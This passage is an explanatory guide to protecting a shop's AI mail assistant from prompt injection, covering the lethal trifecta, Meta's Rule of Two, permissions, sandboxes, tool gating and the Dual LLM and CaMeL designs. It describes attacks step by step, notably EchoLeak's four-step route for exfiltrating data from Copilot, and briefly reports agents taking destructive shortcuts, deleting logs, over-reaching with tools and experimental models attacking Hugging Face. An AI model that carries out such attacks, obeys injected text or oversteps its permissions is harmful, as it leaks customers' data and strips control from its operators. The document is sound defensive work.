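The firm could have employees answer the mail instead of an agent. An attacker then can't use injected text to misuse an agent's tools, although a convincing false message may still deceive an employee.

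It could also use ordinary software with fixed steps. A customer would enter an order number in a web form, choose "arrived damaged" and upload a photo, and the program would pay the refund if the order was recent enough. No language model reads the form, so prompt injection is impossible. Dishonest customers could still claim for lamps that arrived intact, and the form couldn't handle a question its designers hadn't foreseen.

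The mildest option is to keep the agent and remove one capability. Some products have a setting for this. IT Brew (2025) reports that companies can turn off agent mode in the enterprise version of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. Atlas also has a "logged out" option, which lets the agent browse without access to the user's accounts.

### The lethal trifecta

To choose which capability to remove, the firm needs to know which combinations are dangerous. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, described the best-known one in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three of these:

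- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal data

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data through an agent only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate externally. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send out the private data. Removing any one of these three capabilities makes this kind of theft impossible.

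External communication is the hardest of the three to recognise. Willison calls the routes "almost limitless", because any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image. So can a link that the user might click. He lists 14 earlier cases in commercial products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route out, which left the model as easy to trick as before.

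People who assemble their own agents have no vendor to close the route by which data can leak. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, makes it easy to combine tools from different sources, and even a single tool can bring together untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and could publish what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to a project. Willison concludes that these users can stay safe only by avoiding this combination.

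### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published a broader version on 31 October 2025, borrowing the name from a 2019 rule for Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser. Under that rule, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, programmers should pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

In Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have no more than two of three properties within a session:

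- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a database entry or an account balance. A session lasts as long as the model works from the same sequence of text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta allows it only under supervision, such as human approval.

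The condition about untrusted content is the same in both rules, but Meta widened the other two:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change state |
| Harm in view | Data theft | The most severe results of prompt injection |
| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Supervise the agent |

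Every agent with the lethal trifecta therefore has Meta's properties A, B and C, but an agent can have all three without the trifecta. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete the firm's orders has all three, even if it can't send anything out. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the wider rule because his own covers only data theft.

Meta's fallback, supervising the agent, only reduces the risk rather than avoiding it. Meta's limit also applies only within a single session, which leaves a gap if the agent keeps notes between sessions. If the agent saves an injected instruction on Monday, that instruction is still untrusted content when the agent reads its notes on Tuesday, even if no outsider has written to the agent since.

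### Both rules applied to the mail assistant

The mail assistant reads strangers' emails, looks up customer records, pays refunds and sends replies. It has the full trifecta and all of Meta's properties. Meta's example, an invented Email-Bot for a personal inbox, could avoid property A by reading mail only from trustworthy senders such as close friends. A shop can't limit its customer mail to trustworthy senders, so it has to give up something else.

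| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta? | Meta's properties | Harm an attacker can still cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first designed | Yes | A, B, C | Leaked records, wrongful refunds |
| No refund tool | Yes | A, B, C | Leaked records |
| No records and no refunds | No | A, C | False or abusive replies from the firm's address |
| Looks up records, but only shows staff a plain-text summary | No | A, B | Summaries that mislead staff |
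| Changes delivery details, but can't read records or send mail | No | A and C, and B if the order system is sensitive | Stolen or cancelled deliveries |

In the last version, the agent writes a customer's new delivery address into the order system on request but cannot read existing entries. An attacker could email the agent a request to redirect 200 other people's orders to a rented garage, guessing the order numbers if they run in sequence. This is a hard case because no private data would leak, so the trifecta is absent, but the firm would lose the goods.

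Willison says the Rule of Two covers such harms because it includes the words "change state". But an agent that can change state has only property C, and the rule permits that alongside property A. This agent has all three properties only because property B includes "sensitive systems" as well as private data, so a designer who thinks B is only about privacy will approve it.

Meta's examples support the wider reading. The example agents with only A and C work in a test environment or an isolated browser with no saved logins, where they can't alter anything important. The rule therefore gives the right answer for the delivery agent, as long as someone has already recognised the order system as sensitive.

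Neither rule covers misuse that occurs without an outside attacker. In Van hamme and colleagues' booking example, the agent cancelled paid bookings after an honest request from its own developer. An agent that read only the developer's text would satisfy the Rule of Two and could still make that mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes. Removing the agent's ability to cancel bookings would prevent the loss, whatever its cause.

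### EchoLeak, or a route nobody counted as communication

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so a designer checking its tools might have decided that it couldn't communicate externally.

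Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attack in four steps, each of which defeats a different safeguard:

1. The attacker sends an email that reads like an ordinary business request to the employee, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets it through. The email also tells Copilot not to mention it.
2. When the employee later asks a question, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents. It follows the hidden instructions and writes confidential text into a web address in its answer. Microsoft removes links written in the usual format but misses a format that puts the address at the end of the text.
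3. The address belongs to an image. The chat window tries to load it automatically, so the employee doesn't have to click on anything.
4. The window only loads images from approved sites. A Microsoft Teams service is on the list and will fetch other addresses on request, so the attacker routes the image through it and receives the confidential text.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

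Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. That claim is hard to reconcile with Willison's list, which starts two years earlier, or with Microsoft's statement that no attack took place. EchoLeak is better evidence of how easily a designer can misjudge an agent's capabilities. Copilot only wrote text, but the chat window and the Teams service sent the data out, and neither would appear in a list of the agent's tools. Willison counts loading images as external communication, so by his definition Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta.

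The mail assistant that only shows summaries to staff therefore has to display them as plain text, with no images or clickable links. Another way to avoid the leak is to keep outsiders' emails away from the model. Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages, but its answers then miss relevant information. After the fixes of 2025, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* recorded another Copilot flaw, since repaired, that also let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

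### The argument for avoidance and its weak points

An organisation should not give an agent a capability if no defence reliably prevents prompt injection, an attacker can keep trying, and the organisation can't tolerate the loss that the capability makes possible.

Nasr and colleagues' results support the first premise well. A critic could reply that attacks on a model like Opus 5 succeed too rarely to matter in ordinary business, which may be true for small refunds. The premise also covers only the model, not the software around it, so it is a stronger argument for removing dangerous capabilities than for giving up agents.

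Repeated attempts require an attacker who is willing to make them and a firm that doesn't notice. Both are plausible for a public mailbox, but much less so for an agent that reads reports from five known suppliers, because each failed attempt could expose the supplier who sent it.

The third premise varies most between tasks. Suppose the assistant saves the firm 40,000 euros a year in wages, and the firm expects two wrongful refunds a year at 400 euros each. Dropping the assistant would give up 40,000 euros in savings to avoid 800 euros in losses. But if a single leaked address could lead a violent man to his former partner, the wages saved don't justify the risk to her. The argument is therefore strong against letting the assistant look up any customer's record, but weak against letting it pay small refunds.

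Even where all three premises hold, the organisation has to consider what it gives up and what will replace the agent. In ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, Rob T Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says the productivity gains from AI browsers are real but questions whether companies' security can cope with an agent that has so much access. His view of the gains is a practitioner's impression, but a firm can measure the hours saved in its own trial.

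Having clerks do the work instead may be risky too. Clerks paste the wrong address into replies and believe callers who lie about who they are. If the firm's clerks leak three addresses a year and the assistant would leak one, banning the assistant triples the expected number of leaks. But this comparison leaves out the worst case. A clerk who falls for a trick makes one mistake and may become suspicious, while an injected text that works on the assistant can work again hundreds of times in a morning. The firm should therefore compare how many addresses each could leak on the worst day, as well as the yearly averages.

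### What the cyber security agencies advise

David C limits his advice against using a language model to systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, including David C's own, goes further. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and partners) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The partners are CISA and the NSA from the US, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

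The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping a low-value process may be less risky than giving it to an agent. If half the shop's emails are from customers asking where their parcel is, a tracking page would remove the need to answer them.

They sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings.
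- Design and configuration risks include checking an agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks include harmful shortcuts. An agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, as when one agent's false output misleads the next.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a payment and nobody can work out which one caused the error.

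One of their invented scenarios closely resembles the mail assistant. An organisation uses an agent to handle support tickets and retrieve account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing what the component can access. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that the agent checked earlier, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack doesn't require a malicious email from a customer, so a firm that considers only its inbox would miss it.

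Under the agencies' standard, the mail assistant should not be deployed as first designed, because customer records are sensitive and refunds move money. A version that answers general questions about opening hours and return policies could qualify. The rest of the guidance is less strict, since ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks should never take. Some of the safeguards are meant to stop a low-risk agent from taking on riskier work, but organisations that already use agents for sensitive tasks will probably read them as conditions for continuing.

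### Organisations that have banned agents

In December 2025 the research and advisory company Gartner told businesses to block AI browsers for the time being. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's concerns, including prompt injection, stolen credentials, mistaken purchases and employees who let the browser complete their security training. Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers* adds that these browsers rely on cloud services, so whatever an employee has open may be sent outside the company even without an attack. Gartner would allow trials later, with experienced users and low-risk tasks.

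Mid Sweden University's *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026) announced such a ban in February, citing information security and data protection. It applies to private devices as well as work computers when they are on the university's network. The University of Central Florida (UCF) calls OpenClaw an "insecure platform" and does not approve it for any university system.

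China's restrictions on OpenClaw were less uniform. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Straits Times article that relies on anonymous sources, reports that government agencies and state-owned companies were warned in March 2026 not to install it on office devices. Some notices banned it, in certain cases even on personal phones using the company network, while others only required prior approval. Meanwhile, several local governments were offering subsidies to companies that build on OpenClaw.

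American banks have focused on agents that customers bring with them. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and others were blocking outside agents in October 2026. Citigroup doesn't let these agents log in or make transactions, but it offers limited read-only access through approved providers. The brokerage Charles Schwab is planning connections that would let an agent see balances but not move money. Read-only access stops an agent from making transfers through the connection, but an injected instruction could still make it pass on the private financial data it receives.

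Banks also restrict the agents they build themselves. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report, describes banks keeping passwords out of their agents' reach and separating the agents from critical systems. The banks did this because experimental OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No bank had suffered a similar incident.

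Critics expect employees to ignore bans. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), an opinion piece, calls a blanket ban futile because the technology is already everywhere in business. The reports on banks and OpenClaw partly support this. Bank customers had given their passwords to agents that the banks never approved, Schwab was blocking attempts by major agents "in the tens and twenties" each week, and staff were asked in some of the Chinese notices to report software they had already installed.

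Senior staff may also want exceptions. Coyer reported for Bloomberg Government that the acting head of CISA had used ChatGPT for work under a temporary exception to the agency's block. That case involved a chatbot, not an agent, but a useful agent would create the same pressure for exceptions.

This doesn't show that bans always fail. Schwab knows about the attempts because it is blocking them. An unenforced ban is more dangerous, because an employee who connects a private agent to the firm's mailbox recreates the trifecta where the firm has no logs and no control over the tools. The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* takes a softer approach, treating agent features as high risk until the university approves them and giving staff a list of approved tools. The shop could similarly block unapproved agents from its mailbox and offer employees the version that summarises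 emails in plain text.

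## Reducing the damage an agent can do: permissions, sandboxes and tool limits

If the firm keeps the mail assistant's tools, it can still limit what an attacker gains by taking over the model. It has to set these limits in software that the model can't change, such as the customer database or the payment system. A payment system that rejects refunds above 50 euros does so whatever text the model has read, but an attacker's text could lead the model to ignore a 50-euro limit written in its instructions.

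Most of these limits apply least privilege, a security principle from 1975 that a component should have only the access its current task needs. Agent software often doesn't follow it. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream systems grant authorisation once per session and show the model every connected tool, so they don't have to make permission decisions while the agent runs.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a designer can apply the principle. In the mail assistant, they could look like this:

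- Tool list: the assistant sees the refund tool only while it handles a complaint.
- Call: a question about opening hours doesn't trigger a record lookup.
- Arguments: a refund can't exceed the price of the order.
- Data: a lookup returns the delivery date but leaves out the address.
- Delegation: a second agent that translates emails gets no access to records.

### Permissions tied to the customer and the task

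The assistant was first designed to use its own database account, which can open every customer's record. The design rule that David C mentions would instead give it only the rights of whoever wrote in. When an email arrives, the mail program matches the sender to a customer account. A login service then issues a credential that opens only that customer's records, and the mail program attaches it to every lookup. If injected text makes the model query another customer's address, the database rejects the query, so a leak can expose only the sender's own data.

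For the match to be reliable, the mail program must verify the sender or ask the customer to log in. Otherwise an attacker could pose as the customer, since anyone can forge the sender's name and address shown in an email.

Some tasks require more rights than the requester has. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. If the agent had been limited to the employee's rights, it couldn't have deleted the logs, but it couldn't have installed the patch either. The mail assistant's refund tool also has to use the firm's rights, so it needs other limits.

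The login service could also issue a credential that covers a single order and expires after ten minutes, with the database checking it at every query. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend restricting access to the exact resources, operations and times a job needs, and replacing permanent passwords with credentials that expire when the job is done. A thief who copies such a credential has little time to use it. If the assistant saves an injected instruction in its notes and reads it again later, the old credential will have expired. An injection that acts within the ten minutes can still use the credential.

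The firm can make the assistant's database account read-only, so that the database answers queries but rejects any command to change or delete an entry. With such an account, the agent in Van hamme and colleagues' booking example could not have cancelled the paid bookings. Like the banks' read-only connections, this doesn't prevent leaks. To prevent those, the firm can limit the data a lookup returns. For example, the assistant can tell a customer when her parcel will arrive without seeing her address, and injected text can't extract an address that the database never sent to the model.

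### Limits on amounts, volume and destinations

The payment system can enforce several spending limits at once. It might reject any refund above 50 euros, any second refund for the same order, and every refund after the 20th of the day. The most the firm can lose to wrongful refunds before it reacts is then:

maximum refund × refunds per day × days until someone notices

That comes to 1,000 euros a day, or 3,000 euros if nobody notices for three days. The daily limit has to cover the whole mailbox, since an attacker can write from 20 different addresses. But a shared limit lets attackers use it up on purpose and make honest customers wait.

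The database can limit lookups in the same way. If the assistant normally makes 200 a day, a limit of 300 would stop an attacker from copying the whole customer list in one night. The attacker could still copy 300 records, so the limit works better as a backup to credentials tied to the customer than as a replacement for them.

An allow-list limits software to using or contacting only what is on the list. The program that runs the agent can check every tool call against a list of permitted tools, and the mail server can check every recipient. For the mail assistant, the only permitted recipient can be the sender of the incoming email. The program can copy the sender's address into the reply and give the model no way to enter another one.

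This rule stops leaks if the assistant's credentials also limit it to the sender's records, because a sender who is an attacker can then get only their own. Without that limit, the assistant could send the attacker other people's records. Similarly, the payment system can limit refunds to the card that paid for the order.

### Sandboxes for files and network access

Customers send the assistant photos and PDF files, and a malicious file might exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. To contain the damage, the program creates a sandbox, or closed environment, for each attachment, copies the file into it and runs the text-extraction software there. The operating system blocks the sandbox's access to the firm's other files, and a network filter blocks every connection that isn't on an approved list. The program then takes out the text and deletes the sandbox.

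If the file takes over the software, it still can't reach the firm's documents or send anything out. But the extracted text is untrusted and may contain an injection. The refund and reply tools, like OpenClaw's messaging tool, run outside the sandbox, so the payment system and the database have to protect the money and the records.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise isolating agents from their own logs, so that an agent under an attacker's control can't erase the evidence. They recommend overlapping controls because any single one may fail. They also warn that incomplete or outdated allow-lists can give agents more access than intended. Researchers have published flaws in the sandboxes and allow-lists of coding agents, so firms need to keep this software up to date.

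### Delayed and reversible actions

The payment system could hold every refund until the next morning, and the database could keep deleted entries for 30 days. The firm could then cancel or undo a harmful call, but only if someone notices it before that time runs out.

Delaying an agent's actions so that an employee can check them works better for refunds than for replies. Most customers can wait a day for a 40-euro refund, and an employee can scan a list of 20 pending refunds in a few minutes. Checking 200 held replies for other people's addresses would take much longer.

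### Hiding tools until the task needs them

An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending or deleting emails. If it can see those tools, an injected instruction or a mistake by the model can lead it to use them. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (June 2026) therefore treat the list of visible tools as a security control. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, recalculates the list before every step.

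The method needs a description of each tool that states which facts the tool requires, which facts it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. A program outside the model uses these descriptions to find the best route from what the agent already knows to the goal. It shows the model a high-risk tool only under two conditions:

- The tool is a necessary step on that route.
- The required authorisation is already on record, such as a confirmed recipient for an email.

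If the authorisation is missing, the program offers a tool that can obtain it, such as a confirmation step. If no trusted tool can obtain it, the program stops and requests human intervention.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on RiskGate, a benchmark they built with 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. In 80 of its 182 tasks, a risky tool looks useful although the agent is not yet authorised to use it or the task never needs it. They planted injections in the content the agent reads, with three wordings for each of these 80 tasks. A simple program acted as the agent and followed every injected instruction whose tool was visible to it, which is the worst case.

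| Tools the agent can see | Risky tools visible per step | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those it has the information to run | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those needed next on the way to the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those allowed by Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods. Picking tools by keyword removed most of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because an attacker needs only one risky tool. Showing only the tools needed next accounted for most of the improvement, and the authorisation condition stopped the remaining attacks.

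The last two methods produced the same 25% and 0% with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. This is expected, because no model can call a tool that the software withholds. The 25% also reflects how Iyer and Babu built the benchmark, since 20 of the 80 tasks contain a dangerous shortcut. They acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the method on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo.

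The results assume that the software rejects calls to hidden tools, that the attacker cannot change the user's goal or the tool descriptions, and that text from outsiders never counts as authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let injections forge the authorisation, the success rate rose from 0% to 25%.

The assumption about the goal doesn't hold for the mail assistant, because its tasks come from customers' emails. An attacker can ask for a refund, which makes calling the refund tool a necessary step. Protection then depends entirely on authorisation, which should come from the firm's order system because it can confirm that the sender paid for the order and hasn't already had a refund.

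Hiding tools also helps when there is no attacker. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that choose a more powerful tool than the task requires. The remedies it examines include instructing the model to retry a tool at the same privilege level before moving to a higher one, and training it to do so. If a lookup fails, for example, the mail assistant should try it again before exporting the whole customer table. A program that never offers the export tool prevents that mistake without relying on the model. Most research likewise enforces least privilege outside the model, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026).

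### A refund within the cap that the firm doesn't owe

Permissions determine which tool calls the software will carry out, but an agent can still be misled into making a permitted call that serves a bad purpose.

Suppose a customer buys a lamp for 45 euros and it arrives intact. He writes that it was broken and, in hidden text, tells the assistant that the warehouse has confirmed the damage. The assistant requests a refund of 45 euros. The firm loses the money because the request passes every check: the customer did buy the lamp, the amount is under the cap, the order has had no earlier refund and the money goes back to the card he used.

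The customer may not need hidden text, since a plain lie could work on the assistant as it could on a clerk. To catch the lie, the firm needs a record that the customer can't write, such as a warehouse entry showing that the broken lamp came back. Without one, the caps limit how much false refunds can cost, but the firm can't tell them from genuine ones. Iyer and Babu say their method has a similar limit, since it doesn't prevent the misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation.

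Checking the arguments of a tool call can block an injected action without blocking legitimate uses of the same tool. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a banking task from AgentDojo in which the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An injection in the notice tells the agent to redirect a regular Spotify payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a control that checks only tool names has to allow both or block both. A control that checks arguments can allow a new rent amount and block a new recipient, but it can't verify that the landlord really raised the rent.

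Ordinary attack tests can miss permissions that are too broad. If the model ignores an injection, it never makes the harmful call, so the test doesn't show whether the control would have blocked it. Sharma and colleagues therefore send calls directly to the control, including many that the task doesn't need, and measure how many of the unneeded ones it would allow. They weight each call by its possible harm, from 1 for a harmless lookup to 27 for an irreversible payment. If a control for the mail assistant blocked nine unneeded lookups but allowed one unneeded refund, it would have allowed 27 out of 36 points, or 75% of the weighted harm, despite blocking nine of the ten calls.

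### Tools supplied by others

Permissions also rely on a tool matching its description. In September 2025, a tool called postmark-mcp turned out to do more than its description stated. It was an MCP server that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, and it was available from npm, a public library of software packages. Postmark had no part in the package, which someone else had published under its name.

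The first 15 versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September. The security company Koi discovered the malicious code. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) quotes Koi's co-founder as saying that the copied emails included password resets, invoices and internal memos.

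This attack didn't need prompt injection. The model made a correct call to send a correct reply, and the tool added a recipient that wasn't visible to the model. Hiding the tool until the task needed it would not have prevented this. An allow-list of recipients could have blocked the copy, but only if the firm enforced it outside the tool, at a point that every outgoing email had to pass through.

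Nobody knows how many emails leaked. Koi guessed 3,000 to 15,000 a day, assuming 300 organisations used the package and each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. It based the number of organisations on 1,500 downloads a week, but ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Koi also sells a product that screens such packages. Its account of how the code worked is more reliable, and Postmark describes the same hidden copying.

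The case suggests several checks for a firm that uses other people's tools:

- Confirm in the supplier's own documentation that the package is genuine. Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm at the time.
- Approve a specific version and review the changes before each update. A review of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, so approving the package once was not enough.
- Send test emails and compare the recipients in the mail log with those in the tool call.
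- Keep a list of where each tool is installed. The publisher deleted postmark-mcp from npm, but existing copies kept running.

ASD’s ACSC and its partners similarly recommend keeping an allow-list of tools and versions and checking it regularly. They also warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the firm shouldn't let the assistant pick its own tools from a public library.

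### The cost in lost function and upkeep

Tight limits also block legitimate work. A 50-euro cap means a clerk has to handle the refund for a 60-euro lamp, and an assistant that can reply only to the sender can't forward a complaint to the courier.

Poor settings can block many more tasks. Risk-Aware Causal Gating scores each possible route by adding its number of steps to a weighted penalty for risky tools, and chooses the route with the lowest score. The penalty for a high-risk tool is 4, multiplied by a weight that the operator chooses. Suppose the agent can reach its goal in one high-risk step or four harmless ones. With a weight of 0.5, the risky route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe one scores 4, so the program chooses the risky route, then stops because the tool isn't authorised. With a weight of 2, the risky route scores 9, so the program takes the safe one. In Iyer and Babu's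 tests, a weight of 0.5 blocked half of the tasks that needed authorisation, while a weight of 2 blocked none.

The authorisation steps also raised average token use per task by about 17%, from 2,101 to 2,456, compared with showing only the tools needed next. But tool descriptions would take about 22 times as many tokens if the model were shown all 100 tools, so hiding tools can save money overall.

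Stricter permissions don't always make an agent less useful. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Two of the defences left almost the same amount of unneeded privilege open, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks with the slightly stricter one. The scores also varied with the model that made the permission decisions, and between repeated runs of the same model on the same questions. Fixed rules in a database or payment system don't vary in this way.

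Someone has to maintain the rules. Iyer and Babu had two people rate the risk of every tool and used the higher rating when they disagreed. The mail assistant has far fewer tools, but a new return policy or a new kind of order could still make its limits wrong. Reviewing four tools every quarter would take the firm 32 hours a year if each review took two hours.

Firms may try to save that time by granting broad access once. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation does this for a purchasing agent, giving it access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action is recorded under the agent's name.

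## Separating untrusted text from the choice of actions

Permissions limit what an attacker gains by taking over the model, but injected text still reaches the model that chooses the tool calls. Another group of designs splits the work between two models. One chooses the actions and never reads untrusted content, while the other reads that content but has no tools. A hidden paragraph in a complaint may still fool the second model, but that model can't look up a record or send an email.

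### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed the design that most later ones build on. A privileged large language model (LLM) receives the user's request and has access to the tools, while a quarantined LLM processes untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and moves data between the two models.

If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the system takes four steps:

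1. The privileged model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The controller tells the privileged model that a summary exists but never passes it the text, so an instruction hidden in the email can't reach that model. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to answer with one of a few fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

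Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The pattern also treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text that an attacker has tricked the user into pasting.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They therefore describe agents that can do less. Their common rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They give six patterns that follow this rule to different degrees:

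- In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A shop's chatbot could send a customer a link to her last order or direct her to the password page. Text that a tool returns can't influence the model, because it never gets there.
- In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and nothing it reads later can add a call. Asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans to read the calendar and email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the email.
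- In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A second step combines the answers. A malicious file can pass itself off as an invoice, but it can't affect how the system reads the other files.
- The Dual LLM pattern forbids the model with the tools from reading untrusted text. It can only refer to that text by a name such as $VAR1.
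- In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a complete program for the task before any untrusted text arrives. The program may call tools and models without tools, but no text can add a step to it. As with a fixed plan, an injection can still alter the content of an email.
- The context-minimisation pattern deletes the user's own message once the model has turned it into, say, a database query. A customer who asks for a quote on a car and slips in an order to grant a large discount gains nothing, because the model no longer has her message when it writes the answer.

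Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten invented cases. They suggest the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns for a customer service chatbot, and plan-then-execute, Dual LLM or code-then-execute for an email and calendar assistant. The mail assistant falls between these two cases because strangers tell it what they want, as they would a chatbot, but it has an email assistant's tools.

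### How CaMeL would handle a refund

The Dual LLM pattern does not stop untrusted text from changing the details of an action. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. If an attacker has altered the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the controller will send the document there.

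Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this attack in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to stop it. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, records which earlier values each value came from and checks a policy at each tool call. In Bob's case, the policy could allow emails to addresses the user already trusts and require the system to ask her about any other.

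CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. The mail assistant's requests come from customers, so the trusted request has to be the firm's standing instruction: read the next message, and if it reports a damaged item, refund the order and tell the sender. From that instruction alone, the privileged model might write this:

```
message = get_next_message()
report = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Does the customer report damage, and to which order?",
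    message.text,
    answer = {damaged: yes or no, order: number})
if report.damaged:
    refund(report.order)
    send_reply(message.sender, "We have refunded your order.")
```

The firm also sets two policies on what its tools accept. The refund tool accepts an order number from a message only if the order system lists that order under the sender's account. The reply tool accepts only the sender's address as verified by the mail program, never an address from the message text.

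A customer writes that the lamp in order 5107 arrived broken. The quarantined model reads her message and returns "yes" and 5107, and the interpreter records that both values came from untrusted text. When the program reaches the refund, the interpreter applies the first policy and finds that order 5107 is hers, so the payment system refunds the price it has on record. The reply passes the second policy because the mail program supplied its recipient.

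An attacker sends the same complaint with a hidden paragraph that tells the assistant to look up another customer and put her address in the reply. The privileged model doesn't receive the paragraph. The quarantined model may follow it, but can return only a yes or no and a number. The program has no step that looks up a customer's address, so the attacker receives the same short confirmation as anyone else.

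The attacker might instead make the quarantined model output order number 4982, which belongs to someone else. The program would then request a refund for that order, which the first policy would block but the Dual LLM pattern alone would allow.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues define the central guarantee, control-flow integrity, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). An agent has it if every tool call follows a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, as the word "yes" did in the refund program, but it can't add a branch. CaMeL's policies then restrict the data that goes into each call.

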